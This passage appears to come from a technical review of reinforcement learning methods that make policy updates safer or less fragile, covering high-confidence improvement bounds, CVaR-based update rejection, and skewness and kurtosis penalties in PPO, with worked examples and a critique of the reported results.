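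The guarantee weakens with each round. Over k rounds, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy is at most kδ, where δ is the error probability of one test. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) gives this bound as a correction to the original paper's 2δ. With δ = 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything.

A DQN-style agent that tested each of a million updates would have to lower δ to 1 in 20 million to keep the total error probability at 5%. Even at 900 episodes per test, this would take 900 million episodes. Most updates also improve the policy only slightly, and detecting an improvement a tenth as large takes about 100 times as much data. The method therefore suits occasional policy changes, such as a monthly revision of an advertising system, much better than the inner loop of training. It also bounds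 only the average return, so a candidate with a higher average but a worse tail can pass.

### Rejecting updates that leave the policy fragile

A new policy can earn a high return even though the next update could make it fail. Rahn and colleagues therefore judge an update by what the next update might do. Their procedure computes a TD3 update, samples many possible next updates from the resulting policy, and measures the CVaR of the returns after those updates. It does the same for the policy before the update. If the CVaR has dropped by more than a set tolerance, the procedure undoes the update by restoring the previous networks and stored records.

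Suppose the current policy would earn 20 after 2% of possible updates and 100 after the rest. Its 10% CVaR is (2 × 20 + 8 × 100)/10 = 84. A proposed policy would earn 20 after 5% of possible updates and 105 after the rest, so its CVaR is (5 × 20 + 5 × 105)/10 = 62.5. The procedure rejects the proposed policy unless the tolerance is above about 26%, even though that policy would usually earn more.

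Rahn and colleagues chose CVaR instead of the left-tail probability because CVaR also reflects how low the worst returns are. They found that a CVaR level of 10% balanced robustness and performance best. In tests that started from at least ten trained policies on each of four robot tasks, the left-tail probability fell further after 40 gradient steps with rejection than after 40 steps of ordinary TD3. Forty steps are too few to show whether an agent could learn a task from the beginning this way, or whether frequent rejections would stop it from learning.

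The procedure also requires much more simulation than ordinary TD3, which takes one step per update. Testing 1,000 possible next updates for both the old and the proposed policy takes up to two million simulated steps.

### Penalizing skewness and kurtosis

Jabs and colleagues look for a similar benefit without the extra simulation. They hypothesize that PPO is unstable on tasks where the critic's estimates track post-update returns poorly, as on Walker2D (a correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.74 on HalfCheetah). Their remedy gives PPO a distributional critic and subtracts a multiple of one of two statistics from each advantage:

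skewness = E[(Z − E[Z])³]/σ³

kurtosis = E[(Z − E[Z])⁴]/σ⁴

Z is the return that the critic predicts from the current state, and σ is its standard deviation. Skewness is negative when the unusual returns are mostly bad and positive when they are mostly good. Kurtosis is high when extreme returns of either kind are common.

The table shows the standard deviation of post-update returns, averaged over ten seeds. The second results column is for the rejection method of Rahn and colleagues.

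| Task | PPO | Rejection | Distributional critic only | With kurtosis penalty | With skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |

The kurtosis penalty cut the spread by 75% on Walker2D, with comparable returns, but increased it by 56% on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues see this as support for their hypothesis, because HalfCheetah is the task where the critic tracks returns best and ordinary PPO already has the narrowest spread. But with only four tasks, the one exception would also be the task with the highest correlation a quarter of the time by chance. The hypothesis is also about whether the variance of the critic's values follows the variance of returns across many policies, but the reported correlations compare individual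 values and returns at the end of training. Jabs and colleagues leave a formal theory of why the method should work to future research.

The paper says that the skewness penalty discourages extreme tails, but its formula does the opposite in the case that matters most, a tail of disasters. Such a tail makes skewness negative, and subtracting a negative number raises the advantage. Policy A, the earlier example with one disastrous return in ten, has a skewness of −2.26, and its mirror image B, with one windfall, has +2.26. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty adds 0.23 to advantages in a state with A's returns and subtracts 0.23 in a state with B's. Using the absolute value of skewness would match the paper's description better. The kurtosis is 6.8 for both policies, so the kurtosis penalty is the same for a windfall as for a disaster.

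A further difficulty affects both penalties. As written, each depends on the state but not on the action, so it shifts the advantages of all actions in a state by the same amount. Such a shift, b(s), makes no difference to the average policy gradient:

Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) · b(s) = b(s) · ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

Ilyas and colleagues use the same property to explain why algorithms can subtract a value estimate from the return. So neither penalty can make the policy avoid risky states through the basic gradient.

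The shift can still affect PPO's updates because clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently. With a kurtosis of 6.8 and a weight of 0.1, the shift lowers an advantage of +0.5 to −0.18, so PPO treats a good action as a bad one. The narrower spreads on three tasks may come from side effects like this, or from code that differs from the published formula. The measurements are still evidence that a change to PPO that adds little computation can reduce sensitivity to updates, but they don't support the proposed explanation.

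### The cost of slower learning

All these methods slow learning or require more resources, and an agent that learns slowly spends longer using a poor policy. Suppose the best possible return per episode is 100, and an agent starts at 0, gains 1 with each update and runs one episode after each. By the time it reaches 100, its total return is about 5,000 less than the best policy would have earned. If 5% of the updates also halve the return for one episode, those drops add only about 125 to the loss. With updates a tenth as large, the agent would lose about 50,000 before reaching 100, even if no update reduced its return.

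Once the agent has reached 100, it gains nothing more from full-sized updates but still loses an average of 2.5 per episode to them. Limits on updates are therefore most valuable late in training, unless a single early fall could destroy the robot. They also slow recovery, because a rule that keeps each update small also limits the updates that would repair a damaged policy.

Waiting for statistical proof has a similar drawback. If a hospital needed 900 treatment records before it could change a dosing policy, it would treat all 900 patients under the old policy, even if a better one was available from the start.
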